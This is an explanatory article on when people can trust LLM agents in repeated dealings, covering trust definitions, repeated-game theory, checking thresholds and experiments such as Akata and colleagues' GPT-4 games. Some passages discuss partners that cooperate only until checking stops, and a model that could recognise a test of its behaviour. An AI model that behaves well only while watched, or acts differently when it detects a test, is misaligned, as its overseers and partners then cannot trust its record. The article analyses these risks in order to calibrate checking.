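# Trusting large language models as cooperative partners in repeated interactions

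## What it means to trust a language model as a partner

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Companies now use LLMs as agents by connecting them to email, web search and ordering software, giving them a goal, and letting them work for days or weeks with little supervision. Much of this work involves dealing with the same parties repeatedly. For instance, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate terms with suppliers.

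Suppose an LLM agent reorders stock for a small shop from the same wholesaler every Monday. The wholesaler ships on credit, and the agent pays on Friday. In any week, either side can gain a little at the other's expense. The wholesaler can pack 90 cans and bill for 100, and the agent can dispute an invoice that its own records show to be correct. Both lose if the arrangement collapses. This example resembles a real case. In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model picked stock, set prices and wrote to a wholesaler. The model was not told that the evaluation company Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler.

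Trust involves two separate questions: whether the wholesaler can count on the agent to pay every Friday, even when a false dispute would save the shop money, and whether the wholesaler extends as much credit as the agent's conduct warrants. The wholesaler may demand cash up front from an agent that would have paid every bill, or keep shipping to one that has stopped paying.

### Trust and trustworthiness

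Much of this research uses a definition of trust from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) summarises it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on expectations about that party. In this sense, a wholesaler trusts the agent if it ships on credit, but not if it takes cash first, even if it speaks warmly of the agent. Trust therefore shows in risky choices, and a questionnaire can miss it. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* that people may report that they distrust an AI system and still act on its output.

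The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI, defining trust as a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system in a given context, and trustworthiness as whatever about the system justifies that reliance. The context matters because one party usually trusts another to do a particular thing, so the wholesaler can sensibly trust the agent with a $200 invoice without trusting it with a $20,000 one.

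Ideally, trust matches trustworthiness. Lee and See, who study how people rely on automation, call this calibrated trust, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes it as confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. Too much trust leads to blind acceptance, and too little leads to blanket rejection. Chu and Huang (2026) extend the definition in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, where reliance is calibrated when it fits the evidence about the partner, the consequences of an error and the effort of checking.

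The costs belong in the definition because they affect when checking is worthwhile. Suppose that counting a delivery takes $5 of labour, that an unnoticed short delivery costs the shop $40, and that counting recovers the whole loss. If *p* is the chance of a short delivery, counting saves money when 40*p* > 5, or when *p* is more than one in eight. If the goods are worth ten times as much, the threshold falls to one in eighty, and the shop should count even when the wholesaler has an excellent record. Counting can also be pointless with a bad wholesaler, if the shop can neither claim a refund nor buy elsewhere.

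According to the Stanford entry, past some threshold, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it trusts them. A shop that counts every can in a delivery relies on the count rather than on the wholesaler. It may be right to do so, but a smooth record of deliveries is then weaker evidence of how the wholesaler would behave unobserved.

### Ability and intention

Suppose an agent misses a payment due on Friday. This may be a failure of ability, if the agent lost track of the invoice or sent the money to the wrong account. It may also be a failure of intention, if the agent had the invoice, the money and the right account number but withheld payment anyway. Anthropic's shopkeeper for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. This was a clear failure of ability, because the shopkeeper could gain nothing from the account.

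The right remedy depends on whether an agent fails to pay by mistake or on purpose. Better records or a second check on account numbers will help an agent that makes mistakes, but a threat to cut off supplies will not make it more accurate. The threat might work on an agent that withholds payment because it profits from doing so. A supplier who mistakes a typing error for betrayal can destroy a good arrangement, and will go on losing money if they mistake betrayal for bad luck.

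Whether "intention" applies to software is disputed. Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance by how people react to failure. Someone let down by a friend feels betrayed, not just disappointed as they would be by a broken alarm clock. Yan and colleagues hold that AI systems lack intentions, so trust in them mainly concerns ability and reliability. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* likewise finds that the concept of ability applies fairly well to AI, while benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily" with software. Yet Yan and colleagues also think it is outdated to assume that an AI system cannot reciprocate in any socially meaningful way, and they study LLMs in a game where the model decides how far to reciprocate another player's trust.

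The wholesaler mostly needs a less demanding notion of trust. The Stanford entry describes "risk-assessment views", on which a partner is trustworthy if it is willing to do its part for whatever reason. Critics reply that these views erase the distinction between trust and reliance. They may be right, but the wholesaler can ask whether the invoice will be paid, and what would change that, without settling the argument. A failure of intention can then mean that a model had the means and the information to do its part but took the other action, which experimenters can test for. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) told a model in advance how its partner would behave. If a model still fails to cooperate after being told, a wrong prediction cannot be the reason.

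Motives still matter for predicting what an agent will do. An agent may cooperate because its instructions favour a long relationship or because its training made it agreeable, and the difference shows only when someone changes the instructions.

### Social intelligence

Keeping up a good relationship over many weeks takes several skills, which together make up social intelligence. For the shop's agent they would look like this:

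- predicting the partner: the wholesaler tends to run short before holidays, so this week's delivery will probably come up short too;
- inferring intentions: the ten missing cans were an accident at the warehouse, or they were a trial of how closely the shop counts;
- adapting: ordering earlier, or paying on delivery until the counts improve;
- coordinating: settling on one delivery day when each side would prefer a different one;
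- repairing a breakdown: after a dispute, finding a way back to normal trade without inviting the next short delivery.

A model can have some of these and lack others. In particular, it may predict a partner correctly and still act badly on the prediction, which is why Akata and colleagues examine prediction and action separately. A socially intelligent model is also not necessarily trustworthy, because an agent that can work out exactly how many false disputes the wholesaler will tolerate could use that knowledge to cheat.

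### Four games

Researchers usually study cooperation through games, which in economics are fixed rules that determine what each player receives for every combination of choices. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with human pairs. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) reused them in *Playing Against the Machine* for people who played against an LLM. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff, and the second is player B's.

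| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| A defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 37 instead of 30 if B cooperates and 17 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 17 each instead of the 30 each they would get by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. The false invoice and the short delivery have roughly this structure.

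The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each and may put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. A player gets back only half a token for each one contributed, so each player earns more by keeping their tokens. Yet all four end with 40 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with only 20 if no one contributes. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 50 and the others with 30 each.

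In the trust game, one player has to take a risk before the other moves. In the version that Yan and colleagues use, both players start with $10. The first player, the trustor, sends any part of it to the second, the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then returns any amount it chooses. If the trustor sends $6, the trustee receives $18. Returning $9 leaves the trustor with $13 and the trustee with $19, while returning nothing leaves them with $4 and $28. The amount sent measures trust, though imperfectly, since a generous player may send money without expecting any back. Trustworthiness is measured by the share of the tripled sum that the trustee returns, and the trustor breaks even at one third. Human players return only slightly more than that on average, 0.372 in the meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues use as their baseline.

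The Battle of the Sexes tests coordination. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Both gain if they go to the same place, though the one who prefers it gains more, and neither gains anything if they go to different places. They have to settle on one of two acceptable outcomes, but neither is tempted to cheat. When the game is repeated, people often solve this by taking turns.

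### Tit-for-tat and grim trigger

Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. How much this helps depends partly on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

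Two simple strategies recur throughout the literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then always defects. The example below shows five rounds of each strategy against a partner who defects only in round 2, regardless of the strategy's moves (C for cooperate, D for defect; the strategy's points are listed first, then the partner's).

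| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Points | 30, 30 | 0, 37 | 37, 0 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 127, 127 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | |
| Points | 30, 30 | 0, 37 | 37, 0 | 37, 0 | 37, 0 | 141, 67 |

A player using tit-for-tat punishes once and cooperation resumes in round 4, whereas under grim trigger it never resumes. Grim trigger earns its higher score of 141 only if the partner keeps cooperating while losing. If the partner gives up and defects in rounds 4 and 5, each side ends with 101, compared with the 150 each would have earned from unbroken cooperation.

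Tit-for-tat has its own weakness. When both players use it, one accidental defection can lead to repeated retaliation, even though neither strategy is designed to defect first. If one player defects by mistake in round 2, the other defects in response in round 3, the first does the same in round 4, and the two keep taking turns defecting.

If neither player defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation cannot be told apart, because all three cooperate in every round. Anwar and Georgalos stress that only the rounds after a defection help to distinguish them. Similarly, fifty smooth Mondays at the shop are very little evidence of what the agent would do after the first bad one.

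### How a language model plays

An LLM plays such a game by reading and writing text. Akata and colleagues turned the payoff table into written rules and sent the model these rules, the record of earlier rounds, and a question about its next move. The model answered with a single letter, F or J. A program then added both players' choices and scores to the record and sent the updated text for the next round, for ten rounds in total. They used neutral letters because the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear often in a model's training data, and the model might respond to the words instead of the payoffs. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) and other studies do use those words, and this difference alone is a reason to compare results carefully.

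The model's only record of earlier rounds is the text it is given. Anwar and Georgalos gave their model the conversation and moves from the current game only, so each participant played a partner with no record of earlier games. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) gives an example in which the text lists only the last five rounds, along with running totals of each player's choices and points. By round 7, the list no longer includes a betrayal in round 1. The totals still count it, but they don't show when it happened or what provoked it. A model that appears to forgive the betrayal may therefore be doing so because of what the programmer chose to leave out of the text.

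Agents that work for weeks face the same limit on a larger scale, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window). Anthropic's shopkeeper kept notes for this reason. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a later trial in which the agent also had software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Notes extend a model's memory only if they record the right things and the model rereads them at the right moment. An agent that never recorded the short delivery will not take it into account when it deals with the wholesaler next Monday.

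The model's goal also comes as text. Points matter because an instruction makes them the objective; the model has no other use for them. *Nicer Than Humans* states the player's objective in the same fixed opening text as the rules, and Anthropic instructed its shopkeeper model to make a profit. The same model can seem to have a different character depending on whether it is told to maximise its own score or to build a lasting relationship. Training also affects behaviour. Anthropic suspects that its shopkeeper made many of its bad deals because it had been trained to be helpful.

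Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to one model snapshot, or dated release, under one set of instructions. Anwar and Georgalos used the same December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 throughout so that every session had the same partner. But businesses often upgrade when a better model comes out, so the wholesaler may end up extending credit to a new partner based on the old one's record.

### Kinds of evidence

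Theory can show when cooperation is a sensible choice for players with given payoffs, but it assumes that players pursue those payoffs consistently, and a model's behaviour may depend on its instructions instead. Games among models are cheap to run in large numbers, and every move is recorded. Their main weakness is that the results are sensitive to wording. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* acknowledges that the prompt heavily influences play. The study tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent behaviour, which makes the results steadier but does not show that they hold under the other wordings.

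Tests of how models trust others can also score each decision against a correct answer. Chu and Huang calculate the expected cost of every available action, but they can do this only because their scenarios specify how the partner behaves, and no such description exists for real partners.

Experiments with people involve real money and real human reactions, but the encounters are short. Anwar and Georgalos's sessions with students at British universities lasted under 40 minutes on average. Studies of agent groups can reveal behavior that spreads from one agent to another, which tests of a single pair would not show. But if the agents are all copies of one model, they may all fail in the same way, which might not happen in a market with a mix of models.

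Long simulations and real trade most closely resemble the relationship between a shop and its wholesaler. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Because prices, stock, delays and dishonest suppliers all affect the result, it is hard to trace a bad year to any single failure of trust.

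## Theory: when repeated dealings make cooperation and trust reasonable

Suppose the shop and the wholesaler play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section every Monday. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (37), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (30), P the payoff for mutual defection (17) and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). The wholesaler plays grim trigger. After each Monday, there is a probability δ that the two deal again.

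If the shop always cooperates, it earns R this week, R next week with probability δ, R the week after with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it earns T once. The wholesaler then defects for good, so the shop can do no better than defect too and collect P every week, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

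With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is 7/20, or 0.35. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 30/0.2 = 150, while defecting at once is worth 37 + 68 = 105. The shop gains 7 on the day it cheats and loses 13 in each later week, and it can expect four later weeks. Cheating later doesn't help, because the shop faces the same comparison every Monday.

The wholesaler must also be willing to carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe the general solution, which they credit to the economist James Friedman. After any deviation, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so once both sides are defecting, neither has a reason to stop.

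Tit-for-tat is weaker in this respect. If both sides use it and the wholesaler sends one short delivery by mistake, the shop's retaliation starts the alternating defections described earlier. At δ = 0.8, these are worth about 103 to the shop, while overlooking the mistake is worth 150, so a shop that thinks ahead would not retaliate. For this reason, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a pair of tit-for-tat players fails the stricter test of equilibrium, in which every threat must be worth carrying out.

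Forgiveness can even be the better policy when mistakes are rare but unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Molander's formula for how often a tit-for-tat player can overlook a defection without inviting exploitation. For the payoffs here, the formula gives 65% of the time.

### A known last round

The argument for cooperation fails if both sides know when the relationship will end. Suppose the shop's lease runs out in ten weeks. On the tenth Monday nobody can retaliate later, so both defect. On the ninth, both know the other will defect the following week whatever they do, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier Monday, back to the first. An upper limit known to both has the same effect as an exact date, since both would defect in the last possible week if they reached it, and so also in the week before. The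 benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a biased coin flip after each round to decide whether another follows.

People do not behave as this argument predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and that the other is equally certain. Both must stay certain even after eight weeks of cooperation, which the argument had ruled out.

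A modest doubt about how the wholesaler will play can change the result. Suppose the shop believes that with probability *q* the wholesaler plays grim trigger out of habit, even to the end, and otherwise always defects. Cooperating until the tenth week, unless the wholesaler defects first, earns the shop 307 against the first kind of wholesaler and 153 against the second. Defecting throughout earns 190 and 170, respectively. Cooperation is the better plan once *q* passes 17/134, or about 13%, and in a fifty-week game the threshold is under 3%.

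Fudenberg and Maskin prove much more generally that an arbitrarily small chance of irrationality can support cooperation in a long finite game. The outcome depends on the kind of irrationality that players suspect, and different kinds can support essentially any outcome that an endless game allows. A wholesaler has good reason to doubt that an LLM maximises its payoff, so an end date need not prevent cooperation, but the outcome depends on how the wholesaler thinks the model behaves.

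### Why mutual defection can persist

A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because neither player can escape mutual defection alone. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if players care enough about the future, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes arrangements in which the players cooperate half or even a tenth of the time.

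The players' expectations of each other determine which of these they reach. Suppose the shop must choose between grim trigger and constant defection at δ = 0.8, and thinks the wholesaler is making the same choice. Grim trigger earns the shop 45 more than constant defection if the wholesaler also plays grim trigger, and 17 less if the wholesaler always defects. So grim trigger is the better choice if the shop puts the chance that the wholesaler plays it above 17/62, or about 27%. If both players put that chance lower, they would defect forever, even though each could have earned 150 by cooperating.

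In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton argued more hopefully that reciprocity can spread among self-interested players who are likely enough to meet again. Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs for repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, and tit-for-tat won both of the early ones. Later results have weakened the case for tit-for-tat in particular. It came fourteenth out of fifty in an anniversary tournament that closely copied Axelrod's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A strategy's success depends on which other strategies are present.

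Conitzer and Oesterheld regard the choice among equilibria as an important and neglected problem for AI agents. Standard learning algorithms tend to learn mutual defection when they play each other repeatedly. Even when good equilibria exist, each agent may hold out for the one that slightly favours it, and the resulting combination of strategies may be bad for both.

### When to stop checking

Grim trigger also assumes that each side sees what the other did, but the shop notices a short delivery only if someone counts the cans. Some theorists therefore define trust by how much a player checks. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, count a player as trusting when it checks its partner less after seeing enough cooperation. An observer can measure how much a player checks without knowing its inner states, and separately from whether it cooperates.

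The first case is a wholesaler whose failures are accidents. As in the example of the cans, the shop should skip a check when the chance of failure times the loss is less than the check costs. But the shop doesn't know that chance and has to estimate it from the wholesaler's record.

Suppose an unnoticed failure costs $100 and a check costs $2, so skipping the check saves money on average when the chance of failure is below 2%. The shop starts with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* deliveries without a failure, it estimates the chance that the next one fails as 1/(*n* + 2). This estimate is exactly 2% after 48 deliveries and first falls below 2% after 49. If one of the *n* deliveries failed, the estimate is 2/(*n* + 2), and the shop needs 99 deliveries in all to bring it below 2%.

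| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Skip a $2 check below | Clean rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 9 |
| $100 | 2% | 49 |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 499 |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 4,999 |

These numbers depend on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on very good and very bad partners, and under it 25 clean rounds are enough for the $100 case. The rule also leaves out the value of what the shop learns from a check, which might give it a reason to find another wholesaler. This is a reason to check somewhat more than the rule calls for.

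More importantly, the sum holds only if the partner and the stakes stay the same and failures are independent. A new warehouse manager makes the old record a poor guide. As the table shows, a record long enough for a $100 delivery is far too short for a $10,000 one. If the warehouse fails only in the week before Christmas, 49 clean deliveries between January and early December contain no information about that week.

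### Partners who wait until they are trusted

The rule fails against a partner who behaves well only while the stakes are small. Suppose the shop puts a 10% chance on the wholesaler being a strategist, who delivers in full until the shop stops counting or places a large order. A strategist always produces a perfect record up to that point, so a perfect record can't lower that 10% and can even raise it. Under the uniform prior, an ordinary wholesaler has a one in fifty chance of making 49 clean deliveries, so after seeing 49, the shop should put the chance of a strategist at about 85%. The figure is that high because, under the uniform prior, few honest wholesalers are near-perfect. But even at 10%, skipping the check has an expected cost of $10, five times the cost of checking.

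Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled a contest between a trusting player and an exploiter. The trusting player starts with tit-for-tat and checks every move. Once cooperative moves outnumber defections by three, it cooperates every round and checks only a quarter of the time, returning to tit-for-tat if it catches a defection. The exploiter cooperates until it has earned that trust, then defects. On average, it defects for about four rounds before a check catches it.

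Han and colleagues placed these strategies in a simulated population of 100 players, alongside tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection, and let players copy whoever was earning more. The trusting strategy was the most common when each check cost no more than about 0.3, compared with 1 for cooperating. It did best at an intermediate rate of checking, since checking too often reduces its earnings and checking too rarely lets the exploiter succeed. In games of about 20 rounds with stakes a thousand times higher, the exploiter took over, but the trusting strategy recovered when games were longer. The simulation assumes the exploiter knows exactly when trust begins, which Han and colleagues call the worst case, so a shop has good reason to keep its checking schedule secret.

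A shop can rely on the wholesaler for most deliveries without checking them and still deter cheating. With the earlier payoffs of 37, 30 and 17 and δ = 0.8, the wholesaler gains 7 by cheating once. If the shop switches to permanent defection only when a check reveals cheating, being caught loses the wholesaler 13 in each of four expected later rounds, or 52 in total. Cheating therefore lowers the wholesaler's expected payoff if the shop checks more than 7/52 of the time, or about one week in seven.

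Checking only occasionally also helps when players sometimes defect by mistake, because a player misses many of the other's mistakes and so doesn't retaliate against them. Perret and colleagues found that when such mistakes were possible, trusting strategies helped cooperation in every type of game they studied.

### How language models differ from human players

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that one can run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory or inspect its code. Theories of repeated games usually assume that none of this happens to the players.

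An LLM that starts each session without notes cannot punish the wholesaler for last week's short delivery, so the wholesaler need not fear retaliation. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, study a similar case, in which one lasting player meets a series of temporary partners who each play one round and care only about that round. If both sides move together, or the temporary partner moves second, the temporary partner always cheats, and so the lasting player does too. Cooperation can survive if the temporary partner moves first and knows the past record, because the lasting player can respond at once. The LLM moves second if the wholesaler ships on credit, and first if it has to pay in advance. An LLM without memory matches the temporary partner only if its instructions make it care about the present session alone, but the wholesaler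 often can't see those instructions.

The operator can also change the agent's goal. The payoffs in the threshold describe what the agent pursues under its current instructions. If the shop's owner tells the agent to maximise cash by Friday, future deliveries stop counting, which has the same effect as setting δ to zero. The theory then predicts defection instead of cooperation, even though the model and its record are unchanged.

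New snapshots weaken a track record much more than they weaken incentives. Suppose the shop has a 5% chance each week of installing a new snapshot with no knowledge of past quarrels. A wholesaler who cheats then faces punishment only while the old snapshot stays, so the effective δ falls from 0.8 to 0.76, still far above 0.35. But a snapshot has only about an 8% chance of staying in place for 49 weeks. Most would be replaced before their record was long enough for them to be trusted with an unchecked $100 invoice. A successor may well behave like its predecessor, but the wholesaler would need evidence of that.

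Copies of a model share one disposition, so their records can be pooled. A thousand shops using the same snapshot under the same instructions could together build up 49 clean rounds in a morning, which would be evidence of how the model handles routine invoices. But if a rare invoice format makes the model withhold payment, it may do so in all thousand shops at once, and a wholesaler who supplies them all cannot treat those failures as independent.

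Copies of the same LLM may also play each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the world, favours cooperating with a copy even in a single round, because the copy will probably do the same. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, so it favours defection. The dispute is unresolved, and neither theory describes what an LLM does.

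Finally, a partner may be able to test a copy of the model in advance. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes possible equilibria that are better for both. In some other games it leaves both worse off. The wholesaler would need to run the same snapshot with the shop's actual instructions and notes, and would learn less if the model could recognise the test.

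### Can an agent with nothing at stake be a partner?

In the threshold calculation, a player cooperates because it would lose something later by defecting. When the wholesaler cuts off the shop, the shop loses its supplies, but the model that wrote the false dispute loses nothing. One can argue that the wholesaler's real partner is the shop and that the model is not a partner in the full sense, because a partner is someone the other side can penalize, and nobody can penalize the model in that way. The model's restraint comes from its training and instructions, which other people can change without asking the wholesaler.

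*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers, with the developer bearing the penalty for an unsafe AI system. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from each user, safety costs 2 and the penalty for an unsafe system is 1. With users who never check, an unsafe system earns 9 per round and a safe one earns 8. With users who check every time and leave after one bad round, an unsafe system averages only 0.9 per round over ten rounds. But once most systems are safe, users who don't check do better than those who do, so checking dies out and unsafe systems become more profitable again.

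A penalty of 3 would fix this, since an unsafe system would then earn 7 even from users who never check. But a penalty can't attract users who have already given up on AI, and a developer without users saves money by skipping safety. Bashir and colleagues find that for systems to be both safe and widely used, the penalty must exceed the cost of safety, and checking must be easy enough that users do it at least occasionally.

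The reply to the argument about stakes is that predictable conduct is enough for reliance. The checking rule takes into account the chance of failure, the loss and the cost of a check, but not motive. A wholesaler who deals with a human purchasing clerk for years relies on someone who personally loses little when a payment is late. The definition of trust that Perret and colleagues use also omits motive.

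The reply seems right for routine invoices under stable instructions. It is weaker for the $10,000 order or the week after an upgrade, because the wholesaler has no relevant record for those cases. The wholesaler would normally rely instead on what the partner stands to lose. With an LLM agent, someone else has to bear that loss, for instance the shop, under a contract that makes it pay for whatever its agent does.

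## Two-player games: how well models read and answer a partner

Before extending credit, the wholesaler would want to know how the shop's agent responds to a first short delivery, and whether it notices when the wholesaler's habits change. Two-player games are an easy way to test both. The most detailed early test is by Akata and colleagues, published in final form in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It used five models from 2022 and 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), which had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. The results are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the tests separate understanding a partner from acting on that understanding more clearly than most later work does.

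### Scores across six families of games

If each player ranks the four outcomes from worst to best, there are 144 different games with two players and two options. Akata and colleagues grouped them into six families and had the models play each other for ten rounds per game. They report 1,224 games in total. This number seems to come from the 2023 preprint, because it is divisible by the nine pairings of that version's three models but not by the 25 pairings that five models allow.

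Each score below is the number of points a model earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always played in its favour.

| Family | Feature | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Self-interest leads to a worse joint result | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
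| Unfair | One player can always win | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No stable outcome | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Biased | Both gain by matching but prefer different options | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| Second-best | Both do well by settling for their second choice | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.692 | 0.763 |

A model can score high without cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Akata and colleagues examined most closely, mutual cooperation pays 8 points each and mutual defection 5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator nothing. Two players who cooperate for all ten rounds therefore earn 80 points each. A player can earn the maximum of 100 only by defecting every round against a partner who always cooperates.

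### GPT-4 after one defection

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected for the rest of the game. It finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the defection and kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and the program 82, which is 18 points fewer for GPT-4 and 72 more for its partner.

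GPT-4 was in effect playing grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting in every later round. "Unforgiving" describes this play better than "selfish", though Akata and colleagues use both words. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, even the last, when the partner could no longer retaliate. It earned 80 points, although it could have earned 100 by defecting every time.

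The behaviour was fairly robust when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, paid in points, dollars or coins, and added cover stories. In the trials that varied names and currency, mutual cooperation occurred in at most 10% of rounds in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. GPT-4 had not misread its partner either, since it defected in every round even when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate.

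According to the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3 when it was told, in one added sentence, that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. If it defected only in round 2, each side would finish with 74 points, which is 16 fewer for GPT-4 and 64 more for its partner than if GPT-4 kept defecting. Whoever writes the shop agent's instructions may therefore decide whether it treats ten missing cans as an accident or as a reason to stop cooperating.

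### Predicting a partner without acting on it

In Akata and colleagues' version of the Battle of the Sexes, when both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. They paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds, and GPT-4 scored 50 points to the program's 35. Had GPT-4 alternated in step with the program, each would have scored 85. GPT-4's unforgiving play had raised its own score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here always choosing its favourite left it 35 points worse off, so self-interest can't explain that choice.

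To check whether GPT-4 had failed to spot the pattern, the researchers also asked it to predict the other player's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they presented the same game as one between two strangers. So GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but didn't base its own choices on those predictions.

Akata and colleagues remedied this by asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before each choice, a technique they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 then took turns from round 5, and the players matched in eight rounds out of ten. This plausibly worked because a language model's next word depends on the text before it. If the model must answer at once with a letter, that text contains no prediction of the partner's next move. Once the model has written a prediction, its choice can depend on it. Newer models that write out their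 reasoning before answering may make such predictions without being asked. If so, the gap would partly result from the 2023 set-up.

Later evidence on coordination is limited and not very encouraging. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) ran the repeated Battle of the Sexes in several languages, including English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Results varied much more between models and languages than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents that could exchange messages coordinated less well than agents that could not. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) studied conversation instead of payoffs, and found that people and chat models both form conventions, but not with each other. A model that coordinates well with copies of itself may therefore still coordinate poorly with a human wholesaler.

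### The experiment with human players

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of each game. They told participants that the partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4, either in its basic form or with the instruction to predict first.

In the Battle of the Sexes, people playing with the prompted version scored higher (regression coefficient 0.74, 95% interval 0.32 to 1.15) and matched with their partner more often (0.33, 0.15 to 0.51). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly (0.24, 0.05 to 0.42), but people's scores did not detectably change (0.10, −0.31 to 0.51). Participants also took the prompted version for a human more often (0.54), but the printed interval for this result, 0.05 to 0.42, must be an error because it doesn't contain the coefficient.

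The prompt therefore helped real partners as well as scripted ones, mainly in coordination tasks. Because participants didn't know what they were playing against, the experiment gives little evidence of how people treat a partner they know to be an AI.

### Are models more forgiving than people?

*Nicer Than Humans* seems to contradict the view that language models are unforgiving. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and the researchers repeated each game 100 times. When the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate, and the study rates them as more cooperative than people. Llama 3 was much harsher. It cooperated in nearly all rounds with a partner who never defected, but in under 30% of rounds with any partner who ever did.

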